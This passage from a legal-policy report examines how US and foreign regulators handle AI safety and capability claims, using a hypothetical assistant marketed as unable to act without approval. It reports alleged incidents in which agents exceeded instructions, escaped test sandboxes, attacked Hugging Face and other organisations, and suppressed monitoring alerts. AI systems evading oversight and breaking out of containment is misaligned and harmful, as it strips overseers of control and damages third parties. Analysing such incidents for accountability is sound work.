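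The FTC still acted on claims about products after the Action Plan appeared. It approved the final Workado order by three votes to none, about a month after the plan, on a date the law firm Fisher Phillips gives as 28 August. The commissioners evidently did not regard requiring a company to have evidence for its claims as an undue burden. DiResta calls the result a "dual approach", in which the FTC pursues false statements about AI but does less about what the products can do. In testimony to a Senate committee in April 2026, Ferguson similarly spoke of "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception".

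This policy gives safety claims more legal weight, because the seller's own statement may be the FTC's easiest basis for a case. Suppose the example assistant had no approval step and its seller said nothing about approval. Under the reasoning in Rytr, the FTC would have to show that the design caused or was likely to cause substantial injury before it could call the design unfair. If the seller advertises that the assistant "cannot act without your approval", the FTC can ask for evidence of that claim. A seller could therefore reduce its legal risk by deleting the claim without changing the software. Its customers would be no safer, but they would at least not be relying on a protection they lacked.

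### The proposed statement on accuracy

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy that takes the same approach. The agency treats secretly steering answers as deception because AI companies have marketed their systems as producing the best output they can, so customers reasonably expect the systems to aim for truthful answers.

DiResta points out that, under the proposal, a wrong answer does not by itself break the law, but a company could be deceiving its customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. The second point matters most for safety claims. It would cover a seller who says that an assistant almost never misreads an instruction when the seller's own tests show frequent mistakes.

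Critics focused on the politics. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports the agency's warning that companies might be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes the resulting conflict for a developer that changes its model to satisfy a state without clearly disclosing the change. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) accuses the agency of presenting political judgements about answers as consumer protection.

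The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argued that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" and that the agency should return to its core work of protecting consumers. The objection has force where the truth of an answer is politically disputed, but little against the FTC's ordinary cases, because a test can show whether a detector classifies 98 or 53 per cent of texts correctly. The statement was still a proposal on 19 August 2026, when DiResta reviewed it.

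### Texas and the hallucination rate

Texas brought a case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement that an AI system makes up. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals about how safe the product was. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024, a week before Operation AI Comply, without paying a penalty.

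The settlement had an unusual remedy. If Pieces advertises such a measurement, it must either explain what the measurement means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to assess the product's performance and keep its marketing consistent with the findings. The obligations last five years and also require Pieces to tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

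Explaining the method matters because the definition of "severe" can leave out most errors. If Pieces classified an invented allergy as severe but an invented family history as minor, its product could make many errors and still have a tiny severe error rate. A hospital that knows the definition can ask whether it matches its own idea of a dangerous mistake. For the example assistant, the equivalent would be a duty to define "act" and "approval", so the seller would have to reveal that opening a link does not count. But the Texas case concerned a rate, which is a claim about behaviour, and disclosing how someone measured a rate does not prove that an event is impossible.

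### The SEC and investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, treats false AI claims as a harm to investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over statements about their use of AI. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data in its investment predictions, but the SEC found that it had not. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold voice software for drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the software eliminated the need for people to take orders, but most orders still needed human help. Three months later the agency sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, for telling investors that AI completed purchases that contract workers were entering by hand. Fleischaker reports that AI misrepresentations remain a priority for the SEC's technology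 unit, and that shareholders have filed several class actions. These cases cover claims of autonomy that the FTC might miss, but they compensate or protect people who bought securities, so an office that bought the example assistant would get nothing from them.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's most prominent move since September 2026 is an investigation of the leading AI developers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September, after several companies had disclosed that their agents exceeded human instructions and hacked outside websites. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the inquiry began in the summer.

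On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legally enforceable requests for evidence. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

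The agency's demands are not accusations and may not lead to a case. But because they cover both marketing materials and incident records, the agency will be able to compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with what the safeguards did. Checking a claim that a product is safe because of its architecture requires this comparison, and none of the twelve earlier cases involved it on this scale. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. State attorneys general have meanwhile sued OpenAI over what it told users about the safety of its chatbot.

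In an earlier demand to OpenAI, described by Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC sought all of the company's advertisements and public statements about the capabilities and accuracy of its products, its disclosures about risks, and any research into how consumers understood them. Claims Journal (2025) reported in September that the agency had been examining since 2023 whether ChatGPT broke consumer-protection law. OpenAI released new versions of the product during those two years.

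### Whether enforcement is enough

Those who think existing law is sufficient can point to how consistently the FTC has applied it. The commission voted 5–0 for the IntelliVision complaint under Khan and 3–0 for the Workado complaint under Ferguson, although the two chairs disagreed sharply about Rytr. Neither case required a new statute or an agreed definition of AI. The FTC can also move quickly, as the Workado case went from complaint to final order in about four months.

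Settlements also influence companies that did not sign them. DLA Piper found that the FTC had used nearly identical wording about AI claims in its orders against Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine and Growth Cave, so lawyers can tell other sellers what to expect. Law firms pass this on to clients, usually with advice to test a claim before publishing it. A company already under an order risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation, according to the Workado announcement. Because the FTC acts against particular statements, honest sellers do not need permission to release a product.

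The FTC's record of recovering money is much weaker. Air AI's operators will pay $50,000 of an $18 million judgment, less than 0.3 per cent, because the FTC accepted that they could not afford the rest. CFO Dive reports that the company had taken in millions. Workado and IntelliVision paid nothing. DLA Piper explains that the agency often has little leverage because, when a complaint alleges only violations of the FTC Act, as in the CMG case, the FTC must first win a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then sue in federal court to recover money. CMG paid because it chose to settle. A seller considering a false "cannot" claim may reasonably expect a first offence to lead to little more than legal fees and a promise to stop.

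Enforcement also comes late. Evolv's scanner had been in schools for years before the settlement. The FTC alleged that Air AI had been misleading customers since at least February 2023, but it did not file its complaint until August 2025. Air AI's customers could notice in the meantime that they were not getting their money back. The buyer of an assistant sold as leak-proof might not discover a leak until a stolen contract turned up, and a refund would not undo the leak.

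Because the agencies prefer to settle, none of the eight main cases produced a court ruling on how much evidence an AI claim needs, and sellers have only the FTC's view. A settled order is also easier to undo than an appeals court ruling. The Rytr order lasted about a year before a commission with different members cancelled it, whereas *Firestone* is still a useful guide to absolute safety claims after more than half a century. Litigation could take years while a false advertisement stayed up, and a loss could leave the FTC with a weaker rule than it has now. But sellers would learn more from one litigated case about the word "cannot" than from several further orders about accuracy percentages.

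Enforcement since 2024 has worked reasonably well against claims that fail in ordinary use or in a simple test. The objections to it are stronger for claims that a product is safe because of its architecture, which can be false for years without anyone noticing. If the example assistant leaked a customer's files and the leak became public, the FTC could probably show that the seller had no adequate basis for saying "Your data cannot leave your company". Judging by cases so far, the likely result would be an order to stop making the claim without evidence, possibly with a modest payment. The agency would have had no obvious reason to investigate before the leak.

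## Have authorities acted on claims about how a product is built?

Authorities have acted on such claims, although the clearest cases concern ordinary software rather than AI. In November 2020 the FTC announced a settlement with the video-call company Zoom, which had advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". That phrase describes how a product works, so the agency could check it without waiting for a customer to suffer a loss.

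### Zoom and the keys

Under end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipients can read a message or follow a call, because the company that runs the service has no key. According to the FTC, Zoom kept keys that could have let it access customers' meetings, and it protected meetings partly with weaker encryption than it advertised. Journalists and security researchers had pointed out the discrepancy in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic was pushing families, schools and businesses onto the service.

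Zoom's claim implied that it could not listen to calls, but it held the encryption keys, so it could. The FTC therefore did not have to show that anyone at Zoom had listened. If Zoom had made only a policy claim, such as a promise that its staff would never listen, the FTC would have needed evidence of eavesdropping to refute it.

Zoom also told some customers that it encrypted their recorded meetings as soon as the meeting ended, but the complaint alleged that some recordings stayed unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. The complaint also challenged a July 2018 Mac update that installed an extra program, which bypassed a warning in Apple's Safari browser and remained after users deleted Zoom. The FTC called the installation unfair and said the update's release notes were deceptive because they did not adequately disclose what the program did.

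The settlement required Zoom to run a security programme, review its risks every year and check every software update for flaws. It also barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices. An outside assessor approved by the FTC must examine the programme every two years for 20 years. The settlement did not require Zoom to pay any money.

Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, voted against the settlement. Chopra objected that it gave no help to users, or to small businesses that had relied on Zoom's claims. Slaughter objected that the order dealt with security but did not directly protect privacy or require Zoom to tell its customers that the claims had been false. The majority preferred to put protections in place at once rather than spend staff time pursuing remedies that a court might refuse. Slaughter's point about notice matters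 most for claims about how a product is built. People who had discussed their health or finances on Zoom could not see that the company held the keys, so they would not know to reconsider what they had said unless someone told them.

The case closely matches the example assistant's second sentence, "Your data cannot leave your company". The assistant sends the text it works on to another company's computers, and the FTC could establish this from the seller's hosting contract, without evidence that a document had been stolen.

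### Snapchat, dental records and OkCupid

Snapchat claimed that photos and videos sent through its app would "disappear forever" when the sender's time limit ran out. In a 2014 complaint, the FTC described several ways recipients could keep them. The time limit worked only in Snapchat's own app, so recipients could open messages in another company's app that connected to the service and save them. For a while, Snapchat also stored videos outside its app's sandbox, where recipients could find them by connecting their phones to a computer. Snapchat accepted 20 years of outside monitoring of its privacy programme but was not fined.

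Snapchat's timer worked as its programmers intended. The company's claim failed because it described what recipients could do, but the timer controlled only one way to access the message. The example assistant has the same weakness because its approval button works for mail but has no effect on web links.

A third case involved business customers. In January 2016 Henry Schein Practice Solutions agreed to pay $250,000 over Dentrix G5, a program for running dental practices that the company had advertised as encrypting patient records. The FTC alleged that the company knew the software used a weaker way of masking data than the federally recommended encryption standard. The order required Henry Schein to notify customers who had bought the program while the company was making the claim. Zoom's order four years later did not require such notice.

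The FTC's 2026 settlement with the dating service OkCupid, by contrast, involved a promise about the company's conduct. The agency alleged that OkCupid had given an unrelated company access to users' photos and other personal data, contrary to its privacy policy. OkCupid had not claimed that its systems made such sharing impossible, so an engineer who examined the service would have found nothing that contradicted the policy. To prove that a company broke such a promise, the FTC needs evidence that the sharing took place, and that evidence is usually in the company's correspondence.

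The Zoom, Snapchat and Henry Schein claims could be proved true or false because each concerned a specific fact about the product: whether Zoom held the encryption keys, whether a Snapchat recipient could keep a photo, and whether Henry Schein's dental software used the standard encryption method or a weaker one. The FTC did not have to estimate a rate, agree on a threshold or find someone who had been harmed. Outsiders could test Snapchat's claim with a phone and a cable, while testing the encryption claims took more expertise and some knowledge of the companies' systems.

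All of these cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the reasoning. They also give sellers a reason to be vague, because a claim of "secure meetings" is harder to refute than a claim of end-to-end encryption and may reassure buyers just as much. The states suing OpenAI face this difficulty, since many of the statements they attack are broader than Zoom's.

### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

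In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

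Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing on two grounds. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets a court stop an activity that endangers the community at large. California could win the nuisance claim by showing that the testing put the public at risk, even if everything OpenAI published was accurate.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). How the court counts violations could therefore affect the total penalty more than the amount per violation.

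The allegations about OpenAI's statements are the part of the complaint most relevant to safety-by-architecture claims. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that its safeguards included robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to keep the models from breaking out. California alleges that these statements misled customers and the public, because OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that the safeguards were too weak. Headwaters Wire reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on severe risks.

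A statement that a sandbox can hold the models is a safety-by-architecture claim about a laboratory, and one escape disproves it. But "We test our models in isolated environments" is closer to "designed to prevent escape" than to "cannot escape", and OpenAI could argue that it was still true after the escape.

The monitoring statements may be easier to test. A court can ask what system was monitoring the agents, whether it raised an alert and who was supposed to respond. If OpenAI did learn of a two-day attack from the victim, that would be strong evidence against a claim of constant oversight.

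The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state cites this number to argue that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated accident. The number alone is hard to interpret because "loss of control" can cover anything from a minor breach of instructions to a serious intrusion. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that most of the cases it had identified were of low severity and had little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a summary of reports by the Guardian and the BBC. Severity matters a great deal to the nuisance claim but much less to a claim that a sandbox holds, because even a harmless escape shows that the barrier failed.

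Pusateri also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. Other developers were sued in the same month, when four nonprofit groups brought a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court under the same statute, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But Pusateri's objection to the state's choice of defendant does little to answer the deception charge, which depends on what OpenAI itself told people.

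The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bot Mutiny knew of no ruling on 17 November, the day after the filing, and OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint in court. The state's claims therefore remain allegations, except for the facts that OpenAI has itself disclosed.

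### Florida's case over "safe"

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) mainly concerns what ChatGPT tells users. It alleges that the chatbot gave advice on killings, encouraged suicide and made minors addicted, while OpenAI marketed it as safe, trustworthy and reliable. The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Florida's consumer statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

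Some of the statements Florida challenges in its complaint are ordinary advertisements, such as a social-media post saying that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Florida also classifies as marketing a page on OpenAI's website that explains how the company thinks about safety and calls it "core to our mission". The state further alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing.

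None of these statements is as definite as a claim about who holds a key. An engineer cannot inspect ChatGPT and find out whether it is "safe", and there is no agreed threshold for adequate testing. Florida may have to argue as the FTC did against Firestone, by showing what ordinary people took "safe" to mean and that the product fell short of it. "Safe by default" is easier to check, because it suggests protections that operate without any action by a parent, and an expert could check which protections a new teenage account has.

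OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes. The complaint mentions two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions. According to Action News Jax, OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged both people to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police.

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone in the Florida case. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In the latest step reported, the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court on 28 September for a temporary injunction. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, the injunction would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and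 from developing new models without independent guardrails. The motion cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents with agents, so Florida now uses failures in OpenAI's laboratory to support a case about its chatbot. Boone reported that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by the time California filed its suit.

### Do safety documents count as marketing?

Both suits depend partly on whether consumer law covers blog posts, safety pages and published policies. These documents often describe how a company tests its models internally, and some do not mention a product for sale.

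The Zoom case supports the states' position. The FTC relied on many blog posts in which Zoom presented its encryption as a reason to use the service, and it treated release notes as capable of deceiving people. The legal definitions are also broad. Florida's statute, which applies much the same deception test as the FTC, defines trade to include offering and providing a service as well as advertising it.

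A better precedent for statements about internal conduct is *Kasky v. Nike*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2002. Critics had accused Nike of tolerating bad conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes, and Nike responded with press releases and with letters to university presidents, athletic directors and others. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the state's unfair-competition and false-advertising laws, alleging that some of these statements were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, which has stronger free-speech protection than advertising. The court held, by four votes to three, that the statements were commercial speech because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to likely customers in order to maintain sales. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question,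 and the parties settled.

If *Kasky* covers statements about a factory's working conditions, which do not change how a shoe fits, it is hard to see why it would exclude statements about a laboratory's sandbox, whose weakness does not change how a chatbot answers. AI developers also have a commercial reason to describe their testing, since a firm choosing an agent to connect to its mailboxes may well read the developers' safety pages before their advertisements.

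OpenAI could argue that statements about internal tests are not material to buyers. The models in the Hugging Face attack were experimental, and customers were not using them. California itself says in its complaint that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases and removes them for experiments. A subscriber whose chatbot works as before might not care how the company contains a different model. The state could answer that a developer unable to contain or monitor its agents internally is less likely to contain them when customers use them. Some customers, like some shoe buyers, may also refuse to buy from a company whose methods endanger other people. Both answers are plausible, but California would need evidence that customers think this way.

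Another difficulty for the states is that developers write some safety documents for researchers and regulators, who know that a sandbox can fail and would read "secure environment" as describing a precaution. Publishing a document on a public website weakens this argument but does not remove it, because the FTC also considers who is likely to read a claim.

The strongest objection to such lawsuits is that they could discourage disclosure. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own reports against it, including its disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers may therefore advise other developers to publish less. After the California ruling, Nike withheld its next corporate-responsibility report from the public. If AI developers did the same, outsiders would learn less about failures inside AI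 laboratories, because they hear about most of them from the laboratories themselves.

A court could protect candid reports of failure by treating them separately from assurances of safety. A developer that writes "our agents disabled a monitor in October" is not misleading anyone, even if a prosecutor later uses that sentence as evidence. The legal risk comes from an earlier claim that monitors watched every test. A cautious company could still delete such assurances.

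California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Under this law, the state does not have to show that a framework is an advertisement. The law covers only developers of the most powerful models and would not apply to the seller of the example assistant.

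For such a seller, what a statement says should matter more than where it appears. "Safety is core to our mission" is close to puffery on any page. But if the assistant's seller wrote on its engineering blog that it tests every release against hostile emails in a sealed copy of a mailbox, an office manager could reasonably take that as a reason to believe the claim "It cannot act without your approval". The blog post would describe specific tests, and the FTC could ask to see the records.

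## How do other countries treat unproved AI safety claims?

A US seller that advertises a claim before testing it has broken the law even if the claim proves true. Canada applies much the same rule to performance claims, as does the British advertising industry's own code. Under EU law and the UK's consumer statute, a seller usually has to produce proof only when an authority or a court asks for it. A seller that had never tested the claim "It cannot act without your approval" would therefore already be in breach in some countries but not yet in others.

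### The European Union: evidence on demand

The main EU law on advertising to consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states write into their own law and enforce themselves. It forbids traders to mislead consumers through false statements or omissions. Under Article 12, once proceedings have begun, a court or authority can require the trader to provide evidence that a factual claim is accurate, if that seems appropriate given both sides' interests. If the trader provides no evidence or too little, the court or authority can treat the claim as inaccurate.

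Article 12 sets no date by which the evidence must exist. Suppose the example assistant's seller had advertised only that the product cannot send mail without a click, and first tested this three months later, after a letter from an authority. Good results could still support the claim. But the seller's published claim was broader. It said the product takes no action without approval, and no test could support that, because the assistant opens links without approval. The authority could ask for proof, and the seller would have none. This is a real advantage when outsiders cannot see a product's permission layer, because the authority does not have to discover the false claim itself.

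But the authority needs a reason to open a case. Davida's *Burden of Proof in Law Prohibiting Unfair Commercial Practices* criticises the directive as a law based on the industrial economy and written before the digital economy developed. The criticism applies to the assistant because its customers may never notice anything to report.

An office that bought the assistant could not rely on the directive, because its preamble on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, leaves transactions between traders to national law. The European Commission explains that misleading advertising between businesses mainly falls under a 2006 directive, which contains a similar power to demand evidence. Someone who bought the assistant for private mail would have more rights, because a 2019 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, requires that consumers harmed by an unfair practice be able to get compensation and, where relevant,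 a price reduction or an end to the contract.

### Italy's chatbot cases

The Italian Competition Authority, which also polices consumer rights, has applied these rules to chatbots. In June 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, alleging that it had not clearly warned users that its answers could be inaccurate, misleading or invented (ECC-Net Italia, *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on "Hallucinations"*). According to *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, from the lawyers' network GALA, the original warning was a general notice that replies were "for reference only", which DeepSeek had not translated into Italian. DeepSeek answered that nobody had found a way to eliminate such errors, and that it was reducing them with better training data and by letting the model consult outside sources.

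The Italian Competition Authority accepted binding commitments from DeepSeek in December 2025 and closed the case, publishing its decision on 5 January 2026 (Reuters, *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek*, 2026). DeepSeek had 90 days to put a permanent warning in Italian below the text box, add another in conversations about legal, medical or financial matters, and translate its terms and conditions. It also promised to train its models to make fewer errors. By the end of April, the authority had closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and against NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several companies' chatbots (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). It made no finding of infringement in any of the three cases.

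These cases were about omissions. DeepSeek had not advertised that its chatbot could not make mistakes, so the authority had no such claim to test. The commitments still suggest that an Italian authority might want the example assistant's seller to tell users that links open without a click, in their own language and on the screen where they work. An accurate sentence in an English help page would probably not satisfy it.

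In its commitments, DeepSeek also recognises that current technology cannot entirely prevent hallucinations. A claim that a product "cannot" do something would therefore be hard to defend if the product's only protection is an instruction to the model, though not if it has a permission layer.

NOVA AI's commitment comes closest to a claim about how a product is built. The company agreed to tell consumers that it only provides a single interface to several chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. This lets buyers know which parts of the product the company controls. The warnings to DeepSeek's users are less informative because they advise people to verify every answer without explaining how.

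### The Commission's questions about containment

Consumer authorities start from what a company told its customers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against developers of general-purpose models. This lets it ask about safeguards that the developers have never advertised.

In October Henna Virkkunen, a European Commission vice-president, disclosed that the Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to two incidents in which agents had hacked outside organisations. One was the Hugging Face attack, and in the other a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026),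 which summarises the Euronews report, says the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. The AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that the Commission had also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU, and that it was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

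*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks that arise from development as well as from sale or use. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research under this requirement.

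Neither argument for the Commission is certain to succeed. The rule on real-world testing seems to have been meant for trials that a company plans, and the companies can say they planned tests in closed environments, from which the agents escaped. The argument based on the duty to assess risks from development is more promising, because that duty would have little effect if every incident before release fell under the exemption. The words "before a model goes on the market" would also give a company less protection if it was testing a model it had already released. No court has ruled on these questions.

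The seller of the example assistant would not receive such a request, because these duties fall on the developer of the underlying model. But if the seller repeated the developer's assurances in its own advertising, consumer law would hold the seller to them.

### The United Kingdom: a statute and an industry code

The UK has one system that resembles the EU's and another that requires evidence in advance. The statutory rules on unfair trading took effect in April 2025 and allow the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to fine companies without first going to court. The CMA sends a company a provisional notice, for example that the company appears to have broken the law, and the company responds. Section 195 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 then allows the CMA to require evidence for any factual claim and, if the evidence is missing or inadequate, to decide that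 the claim is inaccurate.

The CMA can use this power only after it has reached a provisional view against the seller. The power also applies only to the consumer rules. The CMA's guidance *Unfair commercial practices* (2025) gives the example of a firm that sells tractor parts only to businesses, which should look instead to separate regulations from 2008. The example assistant's seller would be in the same position if it accepted only offices as customers. If private individuals could subscribe too, the consumer rules would apply to its dealings with them.

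In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) advised businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers not to overstate what the AI "can or cannot do" (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026). Under the guidance, a business is as responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm designed the agent, and may break the law if it fails to check that its supplier has trained the agent properly. A shop that believed "It cannot act without your approval" and let the assistant handle refund requests could therefore be responsible for the assistant's mistakes. The CMA recommends regular human checks, which would catch a wrong refund more easily than a leak through a web link.

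The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's own regulator, is stricter about timing. Rule 3.7 of the code it applies requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish an advertisement. The assistant's sentence is such a claim, so the seller would need evidence before advertising with it. The code also covers business products, because the ASA's *Scope of the Code* defines a consumer as anyone likely to see the advertisement, "whether in the course of business or not". The seller could not fix the sentence with a footnote about links, because a qualification may clarify a claim but must not contradict it.

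ASA's *P&L Studio* (2026), a ruling from June, applied the rule to an advertisement implying that a phone app could measure blood pressure from a finger on the screen. The ASA's automated monitoring found the advertisement, so nobody had to complain. The company did not reply to the regulator's enquiries. The ASA held that the claim was misleading because it had seen no evidence for it, and did not need to show that the app gave false readings. The claim was about health rather than AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an assistant whose maker could produce no record of testing its approval step.

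The ASA has also applied its code to AI products. Its *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* mentions a ruling against an advertisement for an AI product that made medical claims without the necessary authorisation. It also explains that the regulator can rule only on advertisements, not on what an AI product does. The ASA's *AI as a marketing term* warns marketers that they cannot "just blame a third-party developer" if a product fails to work as promised. An assurance from the company that hosts the example assistant's model would therefore not excuse the seller. The system's main weakness is that the ASA can order a company to withdraw an advertisement but cannot fine anyone.

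### Canada: a test before the claim

Canada's Competition Act requires sellers to carry out an "adequate and proper test" before they make a claim about a product's performance, and it puts the burden of proving that they did so on them. The Competition Bureau, which enforces the Act, expects the test to run under controlled conditions, limit subjective judgement, reflect real use and support the advertisement's general impression. Technical manuals, anecdotes and studies of similar products are not enough, so the assistant's seller could not rely on the model host's documentation or on tests of another assistant built on the same model.

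In Canada, a company can break the law by advertising a claim it has not properly tested, even if the claim is not false. Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, had advertised that customers of its Chatr mobile-phone brand would have fewer dropped calls. In August 2013 an Ontario court dismissed the charge of misleading advertising but found that Rogers had not properly tested its claim beforehand. In February 2014 the court rejected Rogers' due diligence defence and ordered the company to pay C$500,000, according to ICPEN, a network of consumer-protection agencies. York University's *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v Chatr Wireless Inc* concludes that knowing a claim to be true from technological facts or expertise does not satisfy the Competition Act.

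That could be a problem for a claim that a product is safe because of how it is built, since the best support for the claim may be a code review, which is an analysis, not a test. On this reading of *Chatr*, a seller with only a code review could still face a penalty. It could avoid this at little expense by also running the product, attempting each type of action without a click, and recording the results.

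"It cannot act without your approval" seems to be a claim about performance, even if the seller argues that it only describes a feature, because buyers care about the approval step only for what it prevents. The Bureau would probably not make an exception for AI, since the Canadian Marketing Association's *CMA AI Playbook AI Washing* reports that the Bureau treats claims about AI abilities like any others.

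### South Korea and Australia

South Korea's Act on Fair Labeling and Advertising requires businesses to be able to prove the factual claims in their advertisements. If the Korea Fair Trade Commission asks for proof, a business normally has 15 days to supply it. If the business doesn't respond and keeps running the advertisement, the commission can suspend it. The assistant's seller might have time for a quick check of its approval step in 15 days, but probably not for a serious test against attackers, so it would be wise to do the work in advance.

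In 2025 the commission and the Korea Consumer Agency reviewed AI claims for products sold online and had sellers correct about 20 of them. Most of these sellers had called simple automatic functions AI, such as a sensor that adjusts a cooler to the room temperature. An inspector could expose these false claims about what a product is by looking at how it worked. The review did not cover promises that a product could not do something harmful.

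The Australian Consumer Law bans misleading conduct in trade and protects business customers as well as private ones. The regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), can send a company a substantiation notice, which gives it 21 days to supply material that supports a claim. An inadequate reply does not make the claim false in law, although it can in the EU and the UK. The ACCC would generally still have to prove in court that the assistant acts without approval. In October 2025 it sued Microsoft over the price of an AI feature, alleging that the company did not tell subscribers to its office software about a cheaper plan without the Copilot assistant.

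### Testing first or answering when challenged

The table compares what each system would require of the assistant's seller. The figures for fines in the EU, the UK and Canada come from the amended directive on EUR-Lex, the CMA and the Competition Bureau, respectively. Those for South Korea and Australia are the statutory limits as of 2025.

| System | When the seller needs evidence for its sentence | Maximum fine for a company |
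|---|---|---|
| EU consumer directive | When a court or authority demands it | Set by each country, but at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned in coordinated cross-border cases |
| UK consumer statute | When the CMA demands it, after a provisional notice | 10 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| UK advertising code | Before publication | None |
| Canada | Before the claim, in the form of a test | For a first violation, C$10 million or three times the benefit, whichever is greater; 3 per cent of worldwide revenue can replace the benefit figure |
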